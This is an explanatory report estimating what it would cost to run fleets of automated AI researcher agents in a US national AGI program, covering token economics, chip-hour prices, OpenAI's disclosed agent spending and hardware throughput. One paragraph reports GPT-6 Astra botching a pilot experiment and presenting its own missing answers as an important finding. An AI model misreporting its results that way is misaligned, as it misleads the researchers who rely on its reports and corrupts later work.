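# What It Would Cost to Run Automated AI Researchers in a National AGI Program

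## Training a model, running it, and the proposals for a national program

A national AGI program is a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Proposals for one in the United States usually include a cost estimate for the training cluster, the large group of chips that would produce the model. If the model could do AI research, the program would also want to run it as thousands or even millions of AI agents, which would add to the cost because each agent uses chips for as long as it works. An agent is software in which a model carries out a long task step by step, running code and reading the results. Estimating the cost of running agents requires some knowledge of how language models run and how AI companies calculate the cost of computing power, or compute.

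### Tokens, parameters, training and inference

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Models that reason before they answer also generate tokens that don't appear in the answer but still count as output. An agent that spends an hour on a programming problem may therefore produce far more text than the few lines it returns.

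A model is a large set of numbers called parameters, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To produce one token, chips run a long calculation on the text so far, using the parameters to predict what comes next. They repeat this calculation for each new token until the output is complete.

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put the largest training run up to that time at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That run trained Grok 3, a model from Elon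 Musk's company xAI.

That figure is easier to grasp in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, can in theory perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real workloads achieve only part of that speed, and engineers call the share they achieve utilization. At the 40% that Berg and Ho assume, the sum for Grok 3 is:

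4 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 281 million chip-hours

About 117,000 H100s would complete the training run in 100 days. The model's parameters are then a file, which the developer can copy at almost no cost.

Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and it has no such end point. Suppose a program spends T dollars on training and then runs N copies of the model for h hours each, at r dollars per agent-hour. (A copy is one stream of work by the model, and many copies can share one set of chips. An agent-hour is one hour of running time of one copy, whatever it achieves in that hour.) The total is:

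T + r × N × h

T is fixed once the model is trained, but the cost of running the model grows with the number of agents and the hours they work. One agent running day and night for a year adds 8,760 agent-hours, and a thousand agents add 8.76 million. A real program would train one model after another and pay for each training run, but its managers would choose the size of each run in advance. The agents would keep costing money for as long as anyone wanted work from them.

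### What a research program uses its chips for

A program with automated researchers uses compute in three ways. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases or puts to work. Experiment compute is for testing research ideas, including through small training runs. The agents also need their own chips for inference, because planning experiments, writing code and interpreting results all use tokens.

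AI companies have so far spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence. It uses the research and development compute spending that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs for the models each company released made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released.

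These percentages are rough. Around 40% of MiniMax's training total is the estimate for one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Even so, the final run was well under half of the spending at all three companies, so a program that budgeted only for that run would leave out most of the cost of developing a model.

The agents are harder to identify in company accounts because their work fits two of the usual categories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, where inference means serving ChatGPT and other products to around a billion people. An agent that writes code for OpenAI's own researchers also runs inference, but its work is part of the company's R&D. So a large inference figure in a lab's accounts is not by itself evidence of large spending on automated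 researchers.

"Running cost" here means only the cost of the inference that automated researchers use. Suppose an agent spends an hour rewriting part of a training program, then tests the new version overnight on 64 chips. Running cost includes the inference the agent uses during that hour but not the overnight test, which is experiment compute and would cost the same if a person had launched it.

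### Purchase cost and hourly cost

Chips differ considerably in speed, so totals are usually given in H100-equivalents. For its public database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares peak speeds, and Epoch AI describes it as an imperfect proxy for performance in practice.

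Two common measures of what that much compute costs are the purchase price of the chips, along with the servers, networks and buildings around them, and the rate per chip-hour that cloud companies charge to rent them. Confusing the two leads to large errors, since a purchase buys several years of use.

Berg and Ho's figures imply a cost of about $1.60 per chip-hour for the H100. They assume the chip delivers 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar spent on it, which works out at about $45,000 a chip. They also assume hardware is about 80% of the total cost, so the full cost is $45,000 ÷ 0.8, or roughly $56,000. They write off hardware in equal parts over four years, so the hourly figure is $56,000 divided by 35,040 hours.

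| | One H100 | One million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Full purchase cost | $56,000 | $56 billion |
| Purchase cost per year, over four years | $14,000 | $14 billion |
| Purchase cost per hour | $1.60 | $1.6 million |
| Rent for one year at $2.74 per chip-hour | $24,000 | $24 billion |

The $1.60 figure is low because it leaves out interest and assumes that the chip is always in use. If the chip is in use 70% of the time, each useful hour costs about $2.30. A company that rents out chips has to cover interest and idle time and also make a profit. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table uses the $2.74 transaction price.

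Newer chips cost much more to rent. On November 28, Nvidia's B200 was priced at $9.52 an hour and its B300 at $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so it costs a little over $4 per H100-equivalent hour, well above the October price of the H100 itself. Buyers may be paying for features that the H100-equivalent measure leaves out, such as the B200's larger and faster memory, which matters a lot for inference. The price of an H100-equivalent hour therefore depends on which chip provides it.

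Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its total FLOP by the FLOP a chip actually achieves in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. The 281 million chip-hours for Grok 3 would cost about $450 million at $1.60 and $770 million at $2.74. Halving the utilization would double either figure. The same method works for inference, although utilization is usually lower than in training.

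A government program may well report its costs in a different form from the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes in its work on chip users, so their spending on compute is mostly an annual bill. A program that built its own data centers would pay the purchase price upfront. Comparing the two requires converting one cost into the form of the other.

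### How near automated researchers are

An automated researcher is an AI agent that does the work of an AI researcher or research engineer with little or no human direction. None exists yet in the full sense. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports two goals that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025. The company aims to build an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a system that can handle entire research projects on its own by 2028.

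OpenAI says it has met the earlier goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The company now aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the later system differs in that it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

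In OpenAI's internal data, agents succeeded at harder tasks as the year went on, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. The company already prices its researchers' use of agents in dollars of inference per day, so running them is an expense even before full automation. It also says that compute limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

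OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and the company has reasons to announce ambitious targets. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent forecast that is even more aggressive. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. On November 10, they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no large, deliberate slowdown in development. By their definition, roughly, a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. OpenAI's target, as worded, is less demanding because its automated researcher would work under human supervision.

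Only months earlier, the most bullish of these forecasters had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues then made several projections. Extending the trend in the AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending the trend in how much more work staff say they get done with AI gave mid-2028. Their detailed model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

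Several of these methods start from the same evidence about one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters also say they do not yet know why their earlier model was so far off. A 2027 date is therefore uncertain, but only a large error would put automated researchers beyond the planning period of a national program. A program that began in 2027 and kept up with the leading labs could be paying for automated researchers within its first year or two.

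### The proposals and the order of the estimate

The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission used "AGI" to mean systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. Berg and Ho calculated how large a 100-day training run such a project could carry out if it pooled the private sector's chips, but they did not recommend or predict the project.

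The running cost begins with what the chips would do on day 101. The estimate starts with how many copies a program would run, how many human researchers they would match, and what labs already pay for their agents. The cost of one agent-hour then depends on how many tokens an agent uses and how much chip time those tokens need. Multiplying that cost by the number of agents and the hours they run in a year gives an annual bill, with a million agents as the example. Money may not be the tightest limit, so the next step is to check the bill against the supply of chips and the likely change in prices. The agents also have to share those chips with training and experiments, and how a program divides the chips affects how many agents are worth running. Those figures can then be used to check whether a published program budget has any room for the agents.

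## Counting automated researchers and what labs spend on them now

Estimating the cost of a fleet of automated researchers starts with its size, which depends on what counts as one researcher. Writers on automated research count in tokens, hours of running time or completed tasks, so "a million automated researchers" can describe fleets of very different sizes.

Suppose one copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second and runs day and night. Aschenbrenner estimates human thought at about 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The copy writes 4.32 million tokens in 24 hours, so it would count as 90 researchers if we count by tokens. If we count by hours worked, it would count as three, because 24 hours is three eight-hour days. If we count by work finished, and the copy does only as much in 24 hours as a person does in four, it would count as half a researcher.

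| Unit | One copy counts as | Copies in a fleet of "a million researchers" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at 100 a minute for a person | 90 researchers | 11,000 |
| Running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3 researchers | 333,000 |
| Finished work, at four human hours a day | 0.5 researchers | 2 million |

The 50 tokens a second and the four hours of finished work are invented figures, but the calculation shows how much the choice of unit matters. The largest fleet in the table has 180 times as many copies as the smallest and would cost about 180 times as much to run.

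### What tokens, hours and tasks leave out

Tokens are a convenient unit because AI companies bill by the token and engineers can work out how much chip time each one needs. But models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, gives measurements of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens across nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. Counting by tokens would therefore treat it as nearly four times as many researchers as a typical rival. Fable 5.2 did get the highest score, but it answered the same questions as its rivals, so it didn't do four times the work.

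Extra tokens can make the result worse. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. They tried some models at more than one level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The higher setting lowered accuracy in most runs.

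Running time is closer to how people count human labor, but an hour of it isn't a fixed amount of work either. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An agent that writes continuously in fast mode produces 2.5 times as much text per hour, so a program that switched its whole fleet of such agents to fast mode would pay five times as much for the same number of agent-hours.

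An agent's token cost per hour also depends on how much of its time it spends waiting. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes two tests of research skill that suggest how large the effect can be. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours and one small AI chip for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, or 1,800 hours in total. OpenAI's o1-preview used about $2,800 of tokens over those hours, or $1.56 an hour. PaperBench gives an agent a chip for 12 hours to reproduce a research paper. An agent running the closely related model o1 used about $400 of tokens per paper, or $33 an hour. The agents had different software and instructions, so waiting may not explain the whole gap. But an agent in a machine-learning competition probably spends much of its time waiting for small models to train, and it uses almost no tokens while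 it waits.

The same thing happens in real research. OpenAI sorted the tokens its researchers' agents used in 2026 by type of work, and monitoring training runs was among the categories that grew notably. An agent that checks a run every ten minutes can add many hours of running time at very little cost.

Subagents also raise the count, because an agent can split a problem among several helpers, each of them another copy of a model. If four subagents search the same program for one bug, they add four agent-hours every hour, even if three find nothing.

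Completed tasks are the best unit in principle, because they are the output a research program needs, but they are also the hardest to count. Someone has to decide which tasks are representative, how long each would take a person and whether the result is good enough. A count of successes also leaves out failed attempts and human help, and the program has to pay for both.

### What OpenAI disclosed

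OpenAI's September post on research acceleration is the best public evidence on current spending because it covers both the hours agents run and the dollars spent on them. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the human staff's total working time.

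By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these figures at API prices, which are what outside customers pay and differ from the company's own cost of serving the tokens.

Use is very uneven, as the gap between those two dollar figures shows. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* covers people at the company who use its coding agent, Codex, on a given day. By June 2026, those at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several parallel agents.

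The ratio of 3.1 measures running time and is weak evidence of output. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the ratio includes subagents and parallel sessions, and that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in research results. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown significantly, which could have produced much of that increase without any agents.

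OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Some of these people may have little use for coding agents, in which case hands-on researchers use them more than these figures suggest. OpenAI also says that its measurements cover most but not all agent use.

OpenAI measured how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and judge the result. It dropped cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. That figure excludes failures, so agents completed less than half of all such tasks alone. It also doesn't show how much time people spent helping. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to an hour spent finding out why the agent was stuck.

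### A floor of $38 per agent-hour

OpenAI did not publish an average cost per agent-hour, but its figures are enough to calculate a minimum. A tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day, and the next four-tenths use at least $600. The other half use at least nothing. The average per researcher is therefore at least:

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 + 0.5 × $0 = $940 a day

Dividing by the running time gives:

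$940 ÷ 24.8 agent-hours ≈ $38 per agent-hour

This calculation assumes that the dollar and hour figures describe the same people. They may not, because OpenAI refers to the median "researcher" but the 90th percentile "user". If a tenth of the research staff use no agents and the $7,000 figure describes only those who do, then 9% of researchers spend at least $7,000 and the next 41% spend at least $600, which lowers the floor to $35.

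The figures also have to come from the same days, because spending was rising fast. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher spending about $150 to $165 a day going into July and roughly $600 by late August. The running time and the $600 both date from mid-August, but OpenAI says only that the 90th percentile user "now" exceeds $7,000, which could mean early September. If that user was spending $5,000 in mid-August, the floor would be $30.

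Two other assumptions are harder to check. One is that the dollar figures and the running time cover about the same tools. A tool that appears only in the spending would make each hour look too expensive. The other is that a researcher works eight hours a day. If people work ten hours and OpenAI compares agents with those actual hours, each person has 31 agent-hours a day and the floor is again about $30.

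All of these corrections are small next to the amount the floor leaves out. It assigns no spending to the bottom half of researchers and exactly $7,000 to everyone in the top tenth, some of whom must use far more. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a common fit when a few people account for much of the total, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 would give an average of about $3,800 a day, or roughly $150 per agent-hour. About a third of the spending would come from the top 1% of researchers, far above the highest point that can be checked against OpenAI's figures. Unlike the $38 floor, the $150 estimate therefore depends on a guess about the shape of the distribution.

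Tests of Fable 5.2 provide a rough check from another company's model. O'Shei reports that they averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, which works out to about $35 per hour of running time. That is close to the floor for OpenAI, but the match is partly luck, because test questions differ from a researcher's daily work and Fable 5.2 in fast mode would cost several times as much per hour. Still, the tests show that tens of dollars per agent-hour is a normal price for a leading model in late 2026.

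Agents cost at least $235,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days, or $235 million for every 1,000 researchers. At the lognormal average, 1,000 researchers would cost about $940 million a year.

No comparable pair of figures for hours and dollars appears to be public for Anthropic or Google. The closest available figure for Anthropic is its total spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That total also includes training and serving customers. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers who used agents at OpenAI's minimum rate, the agents' inference would be about 0.6% of that total at API prices, or 2.4% at the lognormal average. On either assumption, inference for these agents is a minor expense for a leading lab, even though the amount spent per researcher may already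 be comparable to a researcher's salary.

### From running time to useful work

The $38 is a price for running time, but planners would want to know the cost of replacing an hour of human work. Ord tried to estimate this in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using data from the evaluation organization METR.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. Ord took a METR chart of how the horizon grows with spending per task and divided the spending by the horizon. The result is the model's cost for work that would take a person an hour, which Ord compared with about $120 an hour for a software engineer.

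At their cheapest points, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as models took on longer tasks, so the most impressive results might be too expensive to be practical.

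These dollar figures are probably too high. METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of the older o1, and Ord warns that the true costs could be several times lower. The method can also greatly overstate the hourly cost of a typical task, because it divides the spending limit shown on the chart by the horizon. That limit applies to every task, but an agent that finishes early spends less, and a higher limit extends the horizon partly by allowing success on tasks longer than the horizon itself. The evidence for a rising trend is weak for the same reasons, especially since the highest figures are for o3 and GPT-5, whose prices METR estimated.

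The distinction between an hour of running time and an hour of human work still matters. If an agent costs c dollars an hour to run, gets through s hours of human work in that time, and people accept a share a of what it produces, the cost of an hour of accepted work is:

c ÷ (s × a)

At $38 an hour, an agent that works at human speed and has half its work accepted costs $76 per human-hour of useful work. If it works four times as fast as a person, the cost falls to $19. Speed could therefore more than offset the rejected work, provided that people can tell quickly which half to reject.

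Recent tests suggest that the acceptance rate is still low for complete pieces of professional work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard.

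The 65% figure is the share of criteria met and shouldn't be used as an acceptance rate. A task that met 65% of the criteria still failed, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

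In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An error like this costs more than the agent-hours that produced it, because other agents may design further experiments around the false result and run them on far more expensive chip time.

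Agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Much of the work OpenAI's agents do is writing code for research and infrastructure, so a lab's acceptance rate is probably higher than Epoch AI's test suggests.

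Success rates are lower on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers projects in areas like architecture, video and web applications, with people judging each result against a professional's work. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, about twice the rate of the next-best model in that round. When the test first came out, the best agent managed 2.5%. If agents in a research program had a 15.8% success rate and worked at human speed, the cost of $38 an hour would become $240 per useful hour. AI research involves much more code and less visual design, so this figure is better used as a pessimistic case than as a forecast.

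A strict standard also greatly raises the cost of each success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 costs over $31 per task and fully solves 3% of them, which comes to about $1,000 per fully solved task. A company that could use the partly correct answers would get more for its money, but it would have to pay someone to correct them.

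Trying again after a failure helps less than these divisions imply. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that agents on one customer-service test succeeded 60% of the time in a single run, but succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success each time, the second figure would be under 2%, so the agents must have been dependable on some tasks and weak on others. Repeated attempts are a good use of agent-hours on tasks where success is partly a matter of chance, but they can waste a lot of money on tasks the model can't do.

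These tests make it unwise to assume that all running time is useful, though they don't establish an acceptance rate for AI research. For agents at today's level that work at human speed, $76 per useful hour is a more sensible starting point than $38.

### The same work at very different prices

How a program sets up its agents also affects what their work costs. This setup includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the steps of a task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a study called Exgentic spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest.

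The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also includes cases where cheaper agents scored about as well as more expensive ones. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 40 cents. On one test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On a web-browsing test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while one using GPT-5 and a different scaffold cost $171 and scored 42%.

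Some of these differences may come from bookkeeping. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) reanalyzed 58,197 records from the leaderboard and found that reported costs differed from standardized token-based estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. Srinivasan also took the agents with the best accuracy for their cost and compared each with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the data were insufficient to tell whether the more expensive agent was more accurate.

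That uncertainty calls for caution about any single price comparison, but a 33-fold spread leaves a lot of room for savings even if the true spread is several times smaller. The $38 floor reflects the models and tools that OpenAI's researchers chose in August 2026. A program that sent routine work to cheaper models might pay much less per hour, and one that used the strongest model in fast mode for everything would pay more.

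Finding the better setup costs money because a program has to test its agents before deploying thousands of copies, and again whenever the model or scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, about the price of 21 agent-hours at the floor. Tests closer to real research cost more. PaperBench costs about $9,500 per agent with grading, and eight repeats to measure reliability would cost around $76,000.

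A program could reduce the cost of testing by trying every candidate on a few tasks, dropping the weaker half and giving the rest more tasks until one is left. On SWE-bench, a set of software problems, Srinivasan found that this method could make a good enough choice for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything, if the cost of each task was known in advance. Even without such savings, a hundred full PaperBench evaluations with eight repeats each would cost $7.6 million. At $38 an hour each, 10,000 agents running day and night would spend that much in about 20 hours. Testing is therefore a small cost for a large program, and it would quickly pay for itself if it found a setup that did the same work for even a few percent less.

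### The people who supervise

The $38 running cost excludes human supervision, which a program would also have to pay for. If a researcher spent two hours a day instructing agents and checking their work, that would cost $240 at Ord's figure of $120 an hour. Spread over 24.8 agent-hours, supervision would add about $10 per agent-hour, or about a quarter of the running cost.

Finding enough supervisors would be harder than paying them. OpenAI's 24.8 agent-hours per human workday equal slightly more than one agent running around the clock. At that ratio, a million agents running day and night would need about 970,000 human researchers. If each person used 60 agent-hours a day, as the top 1% of Codex users at OpenAI did in June, the million agents would still need 400,000 people.

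Those ratios reflect how much people at OpenAI chose to use agents in the summer of 2026, and each person may be able to supervise many more. Still, running a million agents would only be practical if they could go for long periods without help, choosing much of their own work and catching most of their own mistakes. Such agents might also use tokens at a very different rate from the ones OpenAI's researchers supervise now, which would change their cost per hour.

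## Calculating the cost of an agent-hour from the hardware

OpenAI's agents cost at least $38 an hour at API prices, but a program that owned its model would pay for chips instead of tokens. The hardware cost of an agent-hour depends on how many agents a group of chips can run at once, which memory usually limits more than arithmetic does.

### Reading the input and generating tokens

An agent works in turns. On each turn, it sends the model everything it has seen and done so far, and the model returns text or a command to run. The chips first process this input, a stage called prefill. Because all of the input already exists, the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

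For each token in an agent's context (the text the model is working from), the chips calculate numbers that the model uses when processing later tokens. The chips store these numbers in memory as the key-value (KV) cache. Each copy of the agent has its own cache, which grows with its context.

The chips then generate the reply one token at a time, which is the decode stage. For each token, they have to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory again, which takes much longer than the arithmetic.

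DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters. According to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, it has about 1.6 trillion of them but uses only 49 billion for any one token. At 4 bits each, those 49 billion take up about 25 GB. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so fetching them takes 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic is about two operations per parameter, which takes around 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit rate. A chip that served a single copy would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. (The whole model is too big for one chip, but splitting it across several leaves the ratio about the same.)

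The remedy is batching, in which the chips generate a token for many copies in the same step, so that one fetch of the parameters serves all of them. Small batches save less for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, because different copies need different parameters. Once the batch is large enough, though, the chips read nearly all the parameters at every step anyway, so another copy adds little to the reading.

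Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each copy has a different one. If memory is the only limit, the speed of each copy is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of parameters + number of copies × KV cache per copy)

When a batch's KV caches are larger than the model's parameters, doubling the length of every context roughly halves the total number of tokens the chips can generate per second. Newer models reduce this effect by compressing the cache or reading only selected parts of it for each token.

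All the caches also have to fit in memory. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B200s and on eight B300s, which have 50% more memory. The B200s had room for about 22 million tokens of context and the B300s for about 43 million. Context capacity nearly doubled because the parameters take up roughly 800 GB in either case, leaving about 700 GB on the B200s and 1,500 GB on the B300s.

When the caches don't fit, the server can move some of them to ordinary computer memory and bring them back when the agent takes its next turn. In one test of AMD's serving software, reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens took about a third of a second, while recalculating it took 2.5 seconds.

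### What agents ask of the chips

AgentX is a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The firm recorded its own employees' sessions with coding agents and published 393 of them. It removed the content but kept the lengths, the timing and the pattern of repeated passages. The benchmark replays these sessions on different chips and measures how many sessions the chips can handle at different speeds.

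The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output, so the model reads about 320 tokens for each one it writes. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source program for serving models, estimates that the chips could take more than 96% of the input from an existing cache instead of processing it again.

The API prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 give an idea of how much this matters. Opus 5 costs $0.50 per million tokens for cached input, $5 for new input and $25 for output. With 96% of the input cached, a turn of median size costs:

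| Part of the turn | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 136,300 | 6.8 cents |
| New input | 5,700 | 2.8 cents |
| Output | 444 | 1.1 cents |
| Total | 142,400 | 10.8 cents |

Without the cache, the same turn would cost 72 cents. With the cache, doubling only the old context would raise the price to about 18 cents, even though the agent would write no more. These are prices rather than costs, but they show why an estimate based only on the tokens an agent writes can leave out most of the bill.

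Subagents raise the cost of reading input. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* explains that a subagent with a fresh context has no cache to reuse, so the chips must process its whole first request. About 44% of the recorded sessions used at least one subagent, and the median among those sessions was four.

The recordings are a reasonable stand-in for agents that write research code, but less so for agents that wait on experiments. The median pause between turns was under four seconds, and the replay caps pauses at five minutes. After an agent waits ten hours for a training run, the chips might have to reload or recalculate its whole context.

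### The cost formula

Measured throughput makes the rest of the calculation simple:

cost per million tokens = number of chips × cost per chip-hour ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Quilici and colleagues use it as a proxy for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are in the same size range. In vLLM's test, 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips ran 48 AgentX sessions at once, with each session receiving about 63 tokens a second while the model was writing. Each chip processed 11,800 tokens a second, counting input, output and cached tokens. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs a very large cloud company $2.31 an hour to own and run. The calculation is:

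16 × 11,800 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 680 million tokens per hour

16 × $2.31 ÷ 680 ≈ $0.054 per million tokens

16 × $2.31 ÷ 48 sessions = $0.77 per session-hour

A session is close to one agent, so an agent-hour costs roughly $0.77 in hardware. This figure is a little too high if each subagent counts as a separate agent, because the session includes the subagents' work.

The cost of $0.054 per million tokens applies to all the tokens a session processes, including those the model only reads. Each session processes about 14 million tokens an hour, or around 100 turns of median size, but the model writes only about 44,000 of them. (The true figure is probably higher, since a few turns are much longer than the median.) Multiplying the cost by the written tokens alone would give a quarter of a cent for the hour instead of 77 cents.

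The cost of an agent-hour depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a little over half as many parameters as Kimi K3, and 12 GB300s ran 256 sessions of it at a similar speed. The chips cost $27.72 an hour, or 11 cents per session-hour, which is a seventh of the cost for Kimi K3.

So does the price of a chip-hour. The $2.31 is a low figure that few buyers could match, and it comes from a July 2026 survey. At the end of November, a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour. If a GB300 rented for the same, Kimi K3 would cost several times as much to run:

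| Kimi K3 on 16 GB300s, 48 sessions | Cost per session-hour |
|---|---|
| Owned at $2.31 per chip-hour, always in use | $0.77 |
| Owned, in use 70% of the time | $1.10 |
| Rented at $10.85 per chip-hour, always in use | $3.62 |
| Rented, in use 70% of the time | $5.17 |

The benchmark keeps the chips at full load, which a real program could do only if it always had work waiting. A program that ran thousands of agents day and night would come closer to full load than a company whose customers mostly work office hours.

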